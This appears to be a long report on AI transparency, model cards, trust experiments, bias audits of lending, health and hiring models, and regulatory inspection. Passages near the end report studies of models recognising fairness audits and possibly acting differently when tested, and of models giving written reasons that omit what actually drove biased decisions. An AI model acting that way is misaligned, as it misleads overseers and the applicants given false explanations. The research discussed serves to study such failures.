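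The card showing overall accuracy produces the most trust, but people who read it still trust the lenders almost equally. The card showing refusals by group produces the least trust, but its readers' trust is by far the best matched to how much each lender deserves. A researcher who measured only average trust would recommend the wrong card. To test O'Neill's aim, an experiment has to vary both whether the system deserves trust and what people read about it. None of the trust experiments below varied both.

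Publishing information may not produce trust. The essay *A Point of View* points out that many people will not find the information, will find it hard to understand, or will be unable to tell whether to believe it. It gives the example of a shop that accepts returns with no questions asked, which is good evidence of quality because the policy would be expensive for a shop that sold rubbish. A lender could send a similar signal by promising every refused applicant a prompt second review, which would cost it more if its first decisions were poor.

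Audits can also help people place trust well, but Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* warns that they don't do so automatically. A good audit gives people reasons to trust or to refuse trust, depending on what the auditor finds. By that standard, an audit succeeds if it makes everyone distrust a discriminatory lender.

### Trusting the model, the lender or the regulator

A survey question about "trust in AI" merges attitudes toward the model, the lender and the regulator, although each calls for different evidence. A loan applicant might believe that the model predicts repayment well but doubt that the lender chose a fair cut-off. She might also distrust both but expect the regulator to catch any discrimination. Test results are relevant to trust in the model, and how the lender handles reviews and complaints to trust in the lender. Confidence in the regulator should depend on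 its enforcement record, which neither a model card nor a refusal letter describes.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* distinguishes trust from reliance, since people can rely on a chair or the weather. On the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, trust involves a commitment. If a friend usually brings enough lunch to share, you may rely on her to do so, but if one day she doesn't, you have grounds to feel betrayed only if she had committed to it. On this view, a loan applicant can only rely on a scoring model, because it makes no commitments, but a lender that advertises equal treatment has made one and can betray her.

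In at least one experiment, disclosing the use of AI affected trust in a message differently from trust in the institution behind it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages written by AI on 1,500 people. When people were told about the AI at the start, they found the message less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but the institution's credibility held up. When they learned about it only afterwards, they thought much less of the institution. On these results, the case for disclosing at the start depends on whether an agency cares more about protecting its reputation or about people absorbing the message.

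### Explaining a disappointing result

The best-known experiment on how much to explain, *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), studied 103 people on an online course who marked each other's essays. Software then adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or lenient markers. Each student also marked their own essay, and Kizilcec used that mark as a measure of the grade they expected.

He randomly assigned the students to three versions of the results page. One gave only the grade. Another added a short description of how the software corrected for markers' bias and accuracy. The fullest version also listed the original marks and showed how the software had adjusted them. Students then rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and accurate the process was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

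| Results page | Grade more than 2 points below the student's own | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The amount of information made no significant difference to trust overall, but it changed the gap between disappointed and other students. The gap was about one standard deviation when students saw only the grade (d = 1.01), disappeared when they also saw the description of the procedure, and returned when they saw the original marks too (d = 1.08). Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused students or drew their attention back to the bad grade.

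The experiment supports explanations less strongly than its fame suggests. Its six groups averaged about 17 students each. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed students and the others within each version, but not the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 among disappointed students, so that rise could be due to chance. About 40% of the narrowing in the gap came from lower scores among the other students, who averaged 4.18 with the grade alone and 3.70 with the procedure.

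The description also told students that the software had corrected the marks for bias, and Kizilcec thinks such a reassurance may be necessary for people to react well. He didn't test whether a false reassurance would work as well.

Orgill (2026) tested transparency in software that grades mathematical proofs. Students who saw the transparent version thought the grader was more accurate than the control group did, but they were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Orgill suggests that these students may already have trusted such software more than students in earlier research did, which would leave less room for trust to increase.

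### Explaining government decisions

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, who studies public administration at Utrecht University, distinguished two kinds of transparency. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, and explainable if the person affected can learn why it produced its result. Roughly, published documentation makes an algorithm accessible, and a letter with reasons makes it explainable. Participants considered either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more.

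Explanations affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to the official who made the decision. But the results differed between the visa and welfare scenarios, so the study did not show that agencies could rely on this effect everywhere. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to foster citizens' trust.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again increased trust, with larger effects where officials had more discretion. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that access to the algorithm mattered as well. FORRT's replication database entry, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, lists the outcome as mixed. The finding that explaining a decision increases trust has therefore replicated better than the finding that publishing the algorithm does little for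 trust.

Larger experiments in the Netherlands also favour explanations. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. They tested it on representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people. Each person in the first sample saw an explanation of the procedure, the rationale, both or neither. Every type of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment tested explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the result they wanted.

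Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, "regardless of the nature of this explanation". That is good news for an agency that deserves trust, but we would also expect this result if reassuring, uninformative cards raised trust. The Dutch experiments did not compare good systems with bad ones, so they don't show whether a revealing explanation would have reduced trust in a bad one.

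### Disclosing that someone used AI

Under the notice rules in Colorado and New York City, organisations must tell people about their use of AI before making decisions about them. Research on this kind of disclosure is less encouraging.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Participants judged the person who used AI rather than the AI itself, and they consistently trusted someone less if that person admitted using it. The reported falls in trust ranged from 16% to 20%.

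In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, the two researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse. Participants read a notice from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half also saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.82 points, so the true drop could be trivial or large. Another experiment by the same team found the same pattern, but independent replications would be more convincing.

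Schilke and Reimann think that disclosure makes a manager's work seem less legitimate. Participants who learned that the director used ChatGPT found his methods less typical and thought he was less committed and less authentic. In a separate study, the researchers asked people to picture an acquaintance who used ChatGPT to make hiring decisions, and analysed written answers from the 76 who had concerns. One objected that the manager was "not paying attention herself to all of the candidates". That is a reasonable worry about a hiring process, and it is useful for a notice to prompt people to consider it.

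The dismissal experiment is only loosely comparable to a lender's notice. The director used AI to write the dismissal letter, not to choose whom to dismiss, and most people expect their manager to write such a letter personally. Loan applicants may already assume that a computer scores their applications. Schilke and Reimann expect the loss of trust to shrink where AI becomes routine.

Results from other fields also vary. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews experiments in which disclosure had similar negative effects for news but could help or harm in advertising. All the experiments used American, Dutch or British samples.

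Losing trust by disclosing AI use gives organisations a reason to keep quiet about it. In a University of Arizona article, Schilke and Reimann say that trust falls even further if someone else exposes the use of AI. That should encourage disclosure, but only where exposure is likely. An employer in New York that posts no notice has so far faced little risk, while one that complies loses trust. Schilke and Reimann therefore think any mandate needs strong enforcement, so that honest organisations are not at a disadvantage.

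### What people tell surveys

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, at least 1,001 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked, "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?"

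| Application | Willing | Neither | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Human resources | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |

Health care was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues attribute this to the direct benefits of better diagnosis and to people's trust in medical professionals. If they are right, some of the reported trust in medical AI is trust in doctors.

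The questions define trust as willingness to rely on a system's output or share information with it. That definition suits someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but is less suited to a job applicant, who usually has no such choice.

Wording also affects how accepted AI appears. Gillespie and colleagues report that 72% of people accept its use, but that figure combines 39% who accept it only moderately with 33% who chose "highly" or "completely".

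Seventy percent of respondents thought regulation was necessary, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurances such as human oversight, reliability monitoring or independent third-party checks. KPMG helped fund the survey and sells assurance services, so it has an interest in that finding, although the university team ran the research independently. Respondents were also predicting how they would feel, without being shown an actual audit.

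Trust has been falling as use has grown. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Gillespie and colleagues think people have learned more about the systems' limits. If they are right, O'Neill would want some of this decline.

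Averages can hide the views of the people most likely to face these decisions. In the survey, 69% of people with high incomes thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. The applications named in the survey did not include credit or public benefits, but the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when paid for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly. A government that relied on a survey of the general public could easily misjudge how claimants will react.

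### Why people ask for information that lowers their trust

A small experiment on news illustrates the apparent conflict between what people ask for and how they react. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 participants read articles with no statement about the use of AI, a one-line statement or a detailed one. Only the detailed statement reduced trust, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detailed statements. Most of those who preferred one line wanted more detail to be available on request.

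Surveys measure whether people want information and experiments measure how they react to it, so these answers are consistent if people want information to decide whether to trust. A diner can ask for a restaurant's hygiene report, find a problem and eat somewhere else without regretting the question.

Experiments also often concern bad news, such as a refused visa or a disappointing grade, while survey respondents can imagine an explanation of any decision, including one in their favour. Legal duties to explain also focus on bad news. If the hypothetical lender approves 810 of its 1,500 applicants, it owes reasons only to the other 690. Kizilcec's results suggest that the wording of the lender's letter affects trust most among those refused applicants.

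The lender could use that knowledge in a way that does not help applicants. Kizilcec advises designers who want to foster trust to aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. In his experiment, only the version that showed students their original marks lost the trust of those who were disappointed, yet they would have needed those marks to challenge the adjustment. A lender that chose its wording to maximise trust might likewise describe its careful procedure and leave out the score, the cut-off and the refusal rates by group.

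## Audits that compare documented behaviour with outcomes

Auditors can find out how a system treats different groups without relying on its documentation. They can compare outcomes for real applicants from each group, or run paired tests, submitting applications that are identical except for a name or another signal of group membership. The two methods detect different kinds of discrimination, so a system can pass one and fail the other.

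### Comparing real outcomes

An auditor of the hypothetical lender would:

1. collect every application from a set period, including refusals;
2. record or estimate each applicant's group;
3. calculate each group's approval rate and the impact ratio;
4. compare error rates among equally creditworthy people, once repayments show who they were;
5. check whether chance could explain the differences.

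The approval rates reflect the combined effect of the model, the cut-off of 60 and the loan officers' choices, which a document about the model alone can't do. But they don't show what caused a gap or whether the lender can justify it. Error rates help with justification, but the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. It could partly solve this by approving a small random sample of applicants who score just below the cut-off and recording how many repay, though some of them would default.

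The auditor has to decide which differences between applicants to control for. Income and the number of missed payments are reasonable choices. Controlling for postcode as well may hide a gap between black and white applicants, because a lender that penalises a black neighbourhood penalises all its residents, whatever their race. The records also leave out anyone who never applied, perhaps because the lender advertised elsewhere.

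### Changing only the name

Researchers first used paired tests on human employers, sending them fictitious applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment, with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively black names lowered the employer reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the same design to language models:

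1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US.
2. For each job they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one.
3. They told a model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate.
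4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

This gave 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named one in 443. In all the others it treated both candidates the same. The gap in interview rates is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain that, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers:

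(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186

If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

Because only the name differs within each pair, the name must have caused the gap. The auditor needs only access to the model, not data about any real person's race. But a name can suggest class, education or citizenship as well as race, so it is harder to tell which of these associations caused the gap.

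Paired tests also miss most disparate impact. The lender with the five-year rule for credit history would pass one, despite its impact ratio of 0.63, because changing an applicant's name would never change its decision. Conversely, if an employer's black applicants are better qualified than its white ones, a biased screening model might select the same share of each group, and only a paired test would reveal the bias.

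### A tool that predicted cost instead of need

In the classic outcome audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They had the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records, far more data than outside auditors usually get.

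The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

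The two findings are consistent because black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care such as transport and work, and worse treatment by doctors. A tool that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

A developer could truthfully have written in a model card that this tool predicts total medical costs, is well calibrated for black and white patients, and does not use race as an input. A table of results by race would have made the card look even better, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. To find the problem, a reader would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, then check the scores against a separate measure of health.

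The impact ratio, which New York's Local Law 144 requires for hiring tools, would also have missed the bias against black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. By this measure, the tool would have appeared to favour black patients, but they were so much sicker that they should have qualified far more often. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the black share of patients above the threshold to 46.5%.

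The team also trained its own models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model's group. A hospital can decide whether to accept that loss only if it knows it has a choice. The target a model predicts is therefore one of the most useful things for a developer to document, provided the developer also explains why it rejected the alternatives.

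Doctors did little to correct the tool. They saw information about every patient above the 55th percentile and considered whether each would benefit from the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

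### Language models as recruiters

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited three embedding models for CV screening. These models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests, but names associated with women in only 11.1%.

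Later audits mostly tested chatbot models, and many found bias in the opposite direction. Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one that significantly favoured white-named candidates. The models released in 2024 or later either favoured black-named candidates or showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar, as these five models show (positive numbers favour white or male candidates, in percentage points):

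| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers shape models' behaviour after initial training. That is plausible, but the study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation of models. The reversal is also not a solution, because discrimination law protects white and male candidates too.

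The size of the bias also depends heavily on the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with short prompts like those in earlier studies, plus an instruction not to discriminate, and the models showed almost no bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the instruction still in place, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6% to 9%. The bias consistently favoured black and female candidates, even after the researchers removed all language about diversity from the company description.

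The effects of small changes were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. A developer that tested only the simple prompts could honestly have documented a gap of under 2%, while an employer that added its own careers page would have had a much more biased system.

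Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. There is good evidence that race mattered, although the colleges also differ in prestige. The researchers had used separate texts, and no information about colleges, to find the direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished black from white people. Shifting that activity to a neutral midpoint greatly reduced the college bias. Across their tests, the same technique kept gaps below 2.5% and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

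*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most reassuring recent audit. It put 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between black and white applicants was −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2). Candidates listed first had a small advantage, about as large as any demographic effect.

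Vohra and Ravikiran checked that their method could find bias by adding known disparities to some of the triage rankings. It recovered the large ones well but could not reliably detect the smallest. They also used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and short prompts, so their tests were more like the ones that Karvonen and Marks's models passed than the ones they failed. The newer models may be fairer, but an employer using its own long prompt would still need to test them with it.

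Models can also recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four copies of one application under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. In 89% of cases, they described a similar request, with only a hobby or neighbourhood changed, as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on groups of applications that varied in quality, which the models rarely identified as tests unless a multiple-choice question suggested it. A model that identifies a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, which makes its documented behaviour a weaker guide. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trial in which, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

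An audit's findings for one task may not apply to another. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $590 to $1,690 a year on a salary of $60,000. Gao and colleagues had found that a DeepSeek model favoured women in interview decisions. An employer that used one model for both tasks might therefore interview more women but offer them lower salaries.

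Part of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions included words like "technical" and the female ones words like "understanding", because people often describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

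A gap of zero can also hide many changed decisions. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, a small Llama model gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three points. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the candidate's name, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. An ordinary fairness audit might miss this instability, even though a candidate could lose an interview because of her name.

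### Whether models state what moved them

A language model can generate reasons for each decision, and an employer could easily copy them into its decision letters. Researchers test whether such reasons reflect what influenced the model's answer by changing a factor that affects the answer and checking whether the reasons include that factor.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. Two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and R1 39%.

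*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study in which they did substantially better, though that study tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

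The evidence from hiring is more worrying. Karvonen and Marks examined the explanations that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in tests where their decisions were clearly biased. A keyword search and a review by another model found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet, using its reasoning mode, also never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning on 63 CVs where it had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Those changes consistently favoured the same groups, so they can't all be explained by small edits tipping borderline candidates, though a few may be.

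Karvonen and Marks think a model that needs to work through a hard problem in writing has to write down the steps it actually uses, whereas it can judge a CV without doing so and produce a plausible justification afterwards. If that is right, written reasons are least reliable for the routine judgements that employers most want to automate. An employer that passed on such reasons in good faith could give a rejected candidate an explanation that is specific and sensible but false.

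### How an honest document can miss discrimination

A credit model's card can be a poor guide to what happens at a particular lender, even if the developer tested the model carefully, reported error rates by group and left nothing out.

The lender's applicants may differ from the people in the developer's test. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy people with long credit histories and 35% of those with short ones. If 10% of the creditworthy people from group B in the test have short histories, the developer will report a wrongful refusal rate of 8% for the group. If half of the creditworthy group B applicants at this lender have short histories, the same model's rate there will be 20%.

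Credit history acts as a proxy in this example, and readers wouldn't necessarily realise that from a model card that correctly lists it as an input. A list of inputs is even less informative for a language model, which can infer race or gender from the name of a college or a choice of adjective.

The lender also sets the cut-off. Imagine 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each group. At a cut-off of 60, the model wrongly refuses 50 from group A and 60 from group B, so the developer reports nearly equal wrongful refusal rates of 5% and 6%. But another 100 people from group A and 300 from group B score between 60 and 69. If a more cautious lender raises the cut-off to 70, the rates become 15% and 36%.

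A lender's staff decide for themselves how to use a model's scores. If loan officers approve 60% of group A's borderline cases and 30% of group B's, the lender is treating the groups differently even if the scores are fair. The developer can't document this because it happens at the lender.

An audit's results can stop applying when the model is updated. Gao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and found a racial gap of 2.12 points in favour of white-named candidates in the first, 0.61 points in favour of black-named candidates in the second, and no significant gap in the third. An employer whose supplier replaced the first model with the second would have had a bias in the opposite direction, possibly without any visible change in the product.

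Small samples are a problem even when the population, cut-off and model all match. For an error rate p measured on n people, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This formula gives the margins mentioned earlier for the lender's model card. A 20% refusal rate has an interval of about 18% to 22% if it comes from 240 wrongful refusals among 1,200 people, but about 10% to 30% if it comes from 12 among 60. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many people.

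A small test is also likely to miss a real disparity. Suppose the true rate of wrongful refusal is 5% in group A and 10% in group B. If the developer tests 60 creditworthy people from group B, the confidence interval for their wrongful refusal rate has only about a 14% chance of lying entirely above 5%. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully report that it found no significant difference from group A's rate. With 1,200 people, it would almost certainly detect the difference. The problem is worst for combinations of traits, because even a large test set may include very few older black women, for example.

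### Data on protected traits

An outcome audit requires some information about each person's group. Obermeyer and colleagues could do theirs because the hospital had recorded how patients described their own race. US lenders must ask many mortgage applicants about race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination, but lenders generally aren't allowed to ask car loan applicants. The hypothetical lender could therefore check its mortgages directly, but would have to estimate the race of its car loan applicants, usually from surnames and addresses.

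Estimates tend to hide disparities. Suppose the lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the two groups are the same size and the estimates are right for 80% of people in each, the auditor will calculate:

- approval rate for people labelled white: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4%
- approval rate for people labelled black: 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6%

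The ratio is now 0.81, and the lender appears to pass the four-fifths test. (This assumes that mistakes in the labels are unrelated to who gets approved, which may not be true of estimates that use addresses.)

In the EU, data protection law makes it especially hard to use data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, though not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception that let developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they restricted access to it and deleted it afterwards. The 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk duties also extended this exception to deployers and to other AI systems. This matters because deployers deal with the real applicants, and many causes of hidden discrimination arise only once the model is in use.

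People who have experienced discrimination may not want to tell a lender their ethnicity, and a lender that holds the information could misuse it or lose it in a breach. One solution is for an independent auditor to collect the data and give the lender only the totals. But the EU exception is optional, so a lender that would rather not know its refusal rates by ethnicity can decline to use it.

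## How regulators and courts have used documentation and explanations

A lender that prefers not to know its refusal rates by ethnicity may still have to answer to a regulator or a court. Regulators can demand far more information than the public sees, but they can't inspect every system, so supporters of documentation hope that companies' filings will help regulators decide which ones to inspect. In the five cases below, people usually noticed a problem through complaints, journalism or outcome data, and documents became useful once an investigator had a reason to ask for them.

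### Choosing 200 systems to inspect

Suppose a regulator oversees 5,000 AI systems, 500 of which discriminate unlawfully, and has enough staff to inspect 200. If it chooses those 200 at random, it will find about 20 of the discriminatory systems.

Now suppose every developer has to file documentation. The regulator flags any system whose filing contains a warning sign, such as an obvious proxy among the inputs, and inspects 200 of the flagged systems.

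| | Random choice | Informative filings | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory systems flagged (of 500) | – | 300 (60%) | 75 (15%) |
| Other systems flagged (of 4,500) | – | 900 (20%) | 900 (20%) |
| Discriminatory share of the systems it can choose from | 10% | 25% | 7.7% |
| Discriminatory systems found in 200 inspections | 20 | 50 | 15 |

Informative filings make the regulator two and a half times as effective. But developers will soon learn which warning signs it looks for, and those whose systems discriminate have the most reason to omit them. If the regulator then flags only 15% of discriminatory systems, it does worse than it would by choosing systems at random, because it spends most of its time on companies that filled in the form honestly.

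The general formula is

discriminatory share of flagged systems = (b × h) ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of systems that discriminate, h is the share of discriminatory systems that the regulator flags, and f is the share of other systems that it flags. Choosing systems by their filings works better than choosing at random whenever h is larger than f, however common discrimination is. In this example, filings stop helping once the regulator flags fewer than 20% of the discriminatory systems.

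The regulator can protect itself by continuing to choose some systems at random. If filings are informative, inspecting 150 flagged systems and 50 random ones would find about 43 discriminatory systems, compared with 50 if it inspected only flagged systems, but it would also let the regulator check its method. The random inspections would find about five discriminatory systems. The regulator should already have flagged three of those if filings are informative, but probably one or none if developers are concealing problems. Five systems are too few to show whether developers are concealing problems in one year, but the pattern would be fairly clear after several years.

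Better filings would also help. If developers had to report how often their models wrongly refuse people in each group, the regulator might flag 90% of the discriminatory systems and 10% of the others. Inspecting 200 of the flagged systems would then find about 100 that discriminate. A developer could still invent the figures, but that is riskier than leaving a field vague.

The example assumes that inspectors recognise discrimination when they see it. Even with informative filings, a regulator that caught only about one problem in 17, as New York City's reportedly did, would find about three discriminatory systems instead of 50.

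### What regulators can demand to see

The EU gives its regulators the widest access. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to their documentation, training data and test data. An authority can also demand the source code, but only if it still needs the code to assess compliance after doing all the checks it can with the documentation and data. For AI used in lending, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor. A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, which should discourage some of the concealment in the example above.

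Article 77, as adopted in 2024, gives a similar right to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as a national equality body. They can ask for any documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether someone broke discrimination law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. A test may be needed because even a complete and accurate file on the hypothetical lender's model might not show how the model treats the lender's own applicants.

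*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, explains that the 2026 amendment delays only the duties in Chapter III. Articles 74 and 77 are in a later chapter, so these authorities can already ask for a high-risk system's technical documentation. For now, there may be little documentation to get, because most developers don't have to write it until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

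Colorado's law requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, but they don't have to file documentation with the state, and Colorado has no equivalent of the EU's public database. The Colorado General Assembly lists version identifiers and changelogs among the required records, so the attorney general could establish which version of a model rejected a particular applicant. But companies only have to keep records showing that they complied with the law's duties on documentation, notice and review, so a lender doesn't have to record its approval rates by group.

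The attorney general also needs reasonable cause to suspect a violation before using the consumer protection law's investigative powers. The office will therefore have to begin with a complaint, a news story or a company's public notice, and can't scan 5,000 filings for warning signs. From January 2028 it must report each year on how many cases it has brought, how many companies it gave time to correct a violation, and how many of those failed to correct it. The reports will show how active the office is, but not how much discrimination it has found.

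American insurance regulators are testing a questionnaire called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, written by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' regulators. It has four parts, and regulators can use as many as they need. The first covers how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what. The others cover how the insurer governs them, details of the high-risk systems, and the data its AI systems use. A regulator can target its oversight by sending every insurer the short first part and reserving the detailed questions for those whose answers cause concern.

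*The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, on the insurance news site Coverager, reports that 12 states began the pilot in March 2026. The states were scheduled to survey companies until 30 September, and a revised version of the tool was due for public comment that month. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the association has since widened the pilot's scope. The NAIC does not appear to have published any results, so it isn't known whether the survey answers have led examiners to insurers they would otherwise have missed.

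The answers have consequences even in a pilot. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice to insurers, warns that they may influence "risk targeting and examination scope". The tool should work this way, but this also gives insurers a reason to answer cautiously. An insurer may be more likely to face an examination if it admits that it has never tested a pricing model by race than if it describes a "robust governance framework".

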